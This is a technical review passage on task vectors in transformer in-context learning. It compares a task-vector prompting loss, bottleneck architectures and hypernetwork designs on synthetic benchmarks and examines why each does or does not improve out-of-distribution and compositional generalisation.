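Yang and colleagues also tested the loss on two benchmarks of artificial languages, where the prompts look more like text. The first is GINC (Xie et al., 2021), which has a vocabulary of 100 tokens. Its documents come from five hidden Markov models, one for each "concept", and the concept is the task latent.

These documents have no separate inputs and outputs, so there is no obvious position for a task vector. The researchers create one by inserting a dummy token, written "-":

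1. Generate a document of 576 tokens from one concept and insert 192 dummy tokens at random positions.
2. Generate ten more tokens from the same concept and insert one dummy token. This is the zero-shot document.
3. Save the hidden state at a dummy token in the long document after the chosen layer.
4. Paste it at the dummy token in the short document and add the resulting prediction error to the training loss.

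A test prompt strings together several short excerpts from one concept and puts the dummy token before the last token of each:

> a b c - d / e f g - h / i j k - l

The model has to predict that last token. Yang and colleagues used an eight-layer model of width 256 and placed the vector at layer 5. It did better than the ordinarily trained model on clean prompts, on prompts where each token had a 10% chance of becoming a random one, and on prompts that switched to a different hidden Markov model at the second excerpt. It also did better under task vector prompting, with each vector taken from a single prompt. (The score for pasted vectors can even exceed the in-context score, because the first dummy token already follows an excerpt from the same concept, which supplies extra context.)

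The clean test in GINC also tests generalisation, since both models train on long continuous documents and are then tested on strings of short excerpts. But the TVP-loss also trains the model on short documents with a dummy token, and the test prompts are made of such pieces. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this extra training and not from the task vector. Training an ordinary model on the same short documents, without pasting anything into them, could test this.

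The second benchmark is RegBench, which Akyürek and colleagues created in 2024. It uses finite automata, each with a set of states. Each state permits certain tokens, and each of those tokens leads to another state. Yang and colleagues drew 100 automata for training, each with up to 20 states and up to 10 permitted tokens per state, from a vocabulary of 40. A prompt contains 32 strings from one automaton, with the dummy token ">" before the last token of each string. The eight-layer model of width 128 had its task vector at layer 4.

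A prediction counts as correct if the automaton permits that token in its current state, so random guessing can score up to 25%. The strings tested were 3, 4, 6 and 9 tokens long. With clean prompts, the TVP-loss improved in-context accuracy only slightly but greatly improved task vector prompting. The accuracy of the model trained with the TVP-loss also held up better than the ordinary model's when 4 of the 32 final tokens were random, and when 4 of the 32 strings came from another automaton.

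These are the most favourable results for the TVP-loss, because the direction of the effect was the same in every condition on both benchmarks. They also show that the loss can create a usable vector at an inserted token, whereas ordinary training produced none at the separators in the regression prompts. But again there are no error bars, and each benchmark result concerns a vector at a single layer. The description of RegBench also does not make clear whether the test automata were new. With only 100 automata in training, a vector could simply label which one produced the prompt, as in Gibson and colleagues' Markov models. The model could then tolerate a few wrong strings as long as the right label remained stronger than the others.

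### A bottleneck in every prompt

Mittal and colleagues turned the split that Hendel and colleagues had proposed, between inferring a task and applying it, into an architecture. A four-layer transformer reads only the demonstrations $S$ and produces one vector, $z(S)$. A second network $p$ receives that vector and the query, and predicts

$$\hat y = p\big(x_q,\, z(S)\big)$$

The second network does not receive the demonstrations, so it cannot compare the query with them. The researchers tried both a four-layer transformer and a feed-forward network as the second network. Their comparison model was a standard eight-layer transformer that processes the demonstrations and query together.

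The researchers compared the designs on ten kinds of task, including regression, classification, simulated voltages in a neuron, visual puzzles from IQ tests and the effects of switching genes on or off. In regression, the unfamiliar queries had three times the spread of those in training. The tasks built from several parts used new combinations of those parts. For example, Alchemy, a game in which potions change the properties of stones, has 167,424 possible sets of rules, and they kept 100,000 for testing.

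The bottleneck models and the standard transformers performed about equally well on both familiar and unfamiliar data. In a separate series of linear regressions with 50 to 250 inputs, the standard transformer was reliably better on unfamiliar queries. The final version of the paper, published in 2025, keeps the conclusion that favouring task-relevant latents doesn't in general improve out-of-distribution performance.

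### The vector contained the right information

One might suspect that the bottleneck models had failed to infer the task. Mittal and colleagues tested this in three ways.

First, they trained linear decoders to predict the true task latent from the vector. On most tasks with a known latent, these decoders worked well and clearly outperformed linear decoders applied to the raw demonstrations. The exceptions were nonlinear regression, where the latent is the full set of weights of a small neural network, and some classification tasks, where the demonstrations did not fully determine the boundary.

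In the steering test, they edited the vector and checked whether the prediction changed correctly. They used Alchemy, where the rules have three hidden parts. They took two tasks that differed in only one part and used distributed alignment search to find a 10-dimensional component of the vector to swap between them. Changing one part of the rules sometimes leaves the correct answer unchanged, so a model can score points without any edit. To correct for this, they computed

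$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{a - b}{1 - b}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy after the swap and $b$ is the accuracy without one. If $b$ were 60% and $a$ were 90%, the relative accuracy would be 75%. The edits worked in the bottleneck model, but the same search failed in the standard transformer.

This helps anyone who wants to inspect or control a model. The swaps also show that the second network responds to the task information in the vector. The failure in the standard transformer is less conclusive, because the search covers only one location at a time.

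Finally, they added a loss that trained the vector so that a linear map could predict the true latent from it. Performance improved only on the visual puzzles, and only slightly. A poor task encoding therefore doesn't explain why the bottleneck failed to help.

### What happened with the true prediction function

The picture changed when Mittal and colleagues replaced the second network with the correct formula. In linear regression, a learned linear map $A$ turned the vector into estimated weights, and the model then multiplied these by the query:

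$$\hat y = \big(A\,z(S)\big) \cdot x_q$$

The models with the correct formula generalised far better and effectively solved most of the tasks. The difficulty had been in applying the task to the query.

Consider a task with one input and a true weight of 2. If the training queries mostly lie between −2 and 2, the second network learns from answers between −4 and 4. A query of 6 requires the answer 12, and nothing in training determines what the network does there. It may have learned an approximation to multiplication that works only in the familiar range. The built-in formula multiplies correctly at any size. If the estimated weight is $\hat w$, its expected squared error is

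$$(w - \hat w)^2\; \mathbb{E}[x_q^2]$$

Tripling the spread of the queries multiplies both this error and the typical squared output by nine, so the relative error stays the same.

Nonlinear regression was again an exception. The built-in formula did poorly there, probably because the demonstrations are not enough to estimate so many network weights accurately. A standard transformer can predict the outputs without estimating the weights. Forcing a model to use an explicit task latent can therefore hurt performance when the latent is much more complicated than the predictions require.

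*Iterative Amortized Inference* (2025) gives some further support for fixing the prediction step. In one of its designs, a network infers the parameters of a linear predictor from the examples and improves the estimate by repeating the inference step. The form of the predictor is fixed in advance, much like the built-in formulas. After training on ImageNet, this model also did well on the smaller images of CIFAR-10, using only in-context examples.

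### New combinations of known parts

Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, tested a different kind of unfamiliar task. Each of their tasks is a small neural network whose first-layer weights are a mixture of six fixed modules $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_6$:

$$y = a \cdot g\big(W x\big), \qquad W = \sum_{m=1}^{6} z_m\, \theta_m$$

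Here $g$ is a fixed nonlinear function, $a$ is a fixed vector and the task latent is the list of mixing weights $z$. Each task has only two active modules. Training used 12 of the 15 possible pairs and held out three: modules 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6. A model that learned each module separately should handle the held-out pairs.

A standard transformer fitted the training pairs fairly well but failed on the held-out pairs. A linear decoder fitted only to the training pairs could still recover $z$ from the transformer's hidden states on held-out pairs. The transformer contained the right task information but did not apply it, which is the same problem Mittal and colleagues found.

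The second design converts the transformer's output into a task code with six entries. A hypernetwork, which is a network that generates weights for another network, then mixes learned modules according to the code to produce a small network that receives only the query as input. This model did generalise to the held-out pairs. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute its success to the bottleneck, which separates inferring the task from carrying it out.

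However, their design both adds a bottleneck and gives the second half of the model the same form as the process that generated the data. In the other group's experiments, a bottleneck with a generic second half brought no general gain, whereas one with the true prediction function did. The hypernetwork is between these two cases because it has the right form but has to learn the modules. Its form most likely accounts for much of the improvement.

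Two further tests in the same study support that reading. In one, Kobayashi and colleagues used a small network with random weights to generate tasks that no mixture of the modules could produce. The hypernetwork model failed completely, while the standard transformer had modest success. In the other, they trained on six pairs of modules, none of which combined a module from 1, 2 and 3 with one from 4, 5 and 6. The hypernetwork model then generalised much worse than when its six training pairs linked all the modules together. Its advantage therefore depends on the new tasks sharing a structure that the model can learn from the training data.

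The researchers chose the settings for both models by their average score on held-out pairs over three random seeds. This makes the hypernetwork's success look somewhat better than it would on completely unseen data, especially since the selected code has exactly as many entries as there are modules. But the standard transformer still failed, even though its settings were chosen the same way.

Later work by some of the same researchers weakens the case that a special architecture is necessary. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained plain feed-forward networks on similar tasks with 16 modules, up to three active at a time. This allows at least 560 combinations, compared with 15 pairs in the earlier study. With enough training tasks, large enough networks handled held-out combinations without any bottleneck. When the network had to identify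 the task from examples, its predictions explained 97% of the variance in the correct outputs. The researchers report in an appendix that transformers needed even less data.

Redhardt and colleagues also gave some networks the true task latent directly. Those that were too small or saw too few tasks still failed on new combinations, and a linear decoder could no longer recover the latent from their deeper layers. Across the experiments, networks generalised better when a decoder could read the task more accurately from those layers. This correlation doesn't by itself mean that placing a task encoding will improve generalisation, because the networks given the true latent show that a good encoding at one layer is not enough if the later layers can't use it.

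### Comparing the designs

| | TVP-loss | Bottleneck with a generic second half | Bottleneck with a hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Yang and colleagues | Mittal and colleagues | Kobayashi and colleagues |
| Where the vector is the only route | In zero-shot prompts | In every prompt | In every prompt |
| Network that applies the task | Upper layers of the same transformer | Separate transformer or feed-forward network | Small network built from learned modules |
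| Unfamiliar data | New functions, corrupted prompts, larger weights | Wider range of queries, new combinations | New pairs of known modules |
| Effect on generalisation | Often equal or slightly better, worse with larger weights | No general improvement | Large improvement |

The type of shift explains part of the disagreement. The linear models trained with the TVP-loss did worse when the weights tripled, and the generic bottleneck brought no advantage when the spread of the queries tripled. Both shifts require the network to compute products outside the range it saw in training, and storing the task more clearly doesn't help with that. By contrast, noise and a change of rule make the task harder to infer but leave the final calculation unchanged, so a better summary of the demonstrations could plausibly help. The clearest gains from the TVP-loss are on tests of this second type.

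The strength of the constraint also matters. Yang and colleagues cite the hypernetwork result as agreeing with theirs, but their TVP-loss is a softer constraint, since it leaves the query free to read every demonstration in a full prompt. If relying more on a task vector improved generalisation, a hard bottleneck should have a larger effect than the TVP-loss, but the generic bottleneck had no effect. The TVP-loss may therefore help for another reason, such as giving the model extra practice in applying an inferred task to new queries. A soft constraint may also be safer, because the model can still read the demonstrations directly when the vector is inadequate.

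Another difference is that the demonstrations can attend to the query in the standard transformers used as comparisons for the two bottlenecks, but not in the causal models trained with the TVP-loss. This makes the direct route easier, and it means that adding a bottleneck changes such a model more than it would change a GPT-2-style one. Repeating the generic bottleneck experiment with a causal comparison model would be useful, though it is hard to see why this would produce a large improvement where there was none before.

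Training on a wider range of tasks is a simpler way to improve generalisation. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on linear functions and found that greater task diversity moved them from a specialised solution to one that worked across the whole space of tasks, without a special loss or bottleneck. Yan and colleagues found that their models handled new tasks with directions nearly perpendicular to the vectors for familiar ones. Because the TVP-loss trains its vector only on familiar tasks, it could strengthen the encoding of those tasks and do little for new ones, at least when the training set contains only a few tasks.

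The module tasks would be a good place to test the TVP-loss directly. One could train causal transformers on the 12 familiar pairs, with and without the loss, and measure their error on the three held-out pairs over perhaps ten random seeds. A third set of models could combine the loss with a hypernetwork that reads the placed vector. If applying the task is the main difficulty, only the third set should generalise to the held-out pairs.
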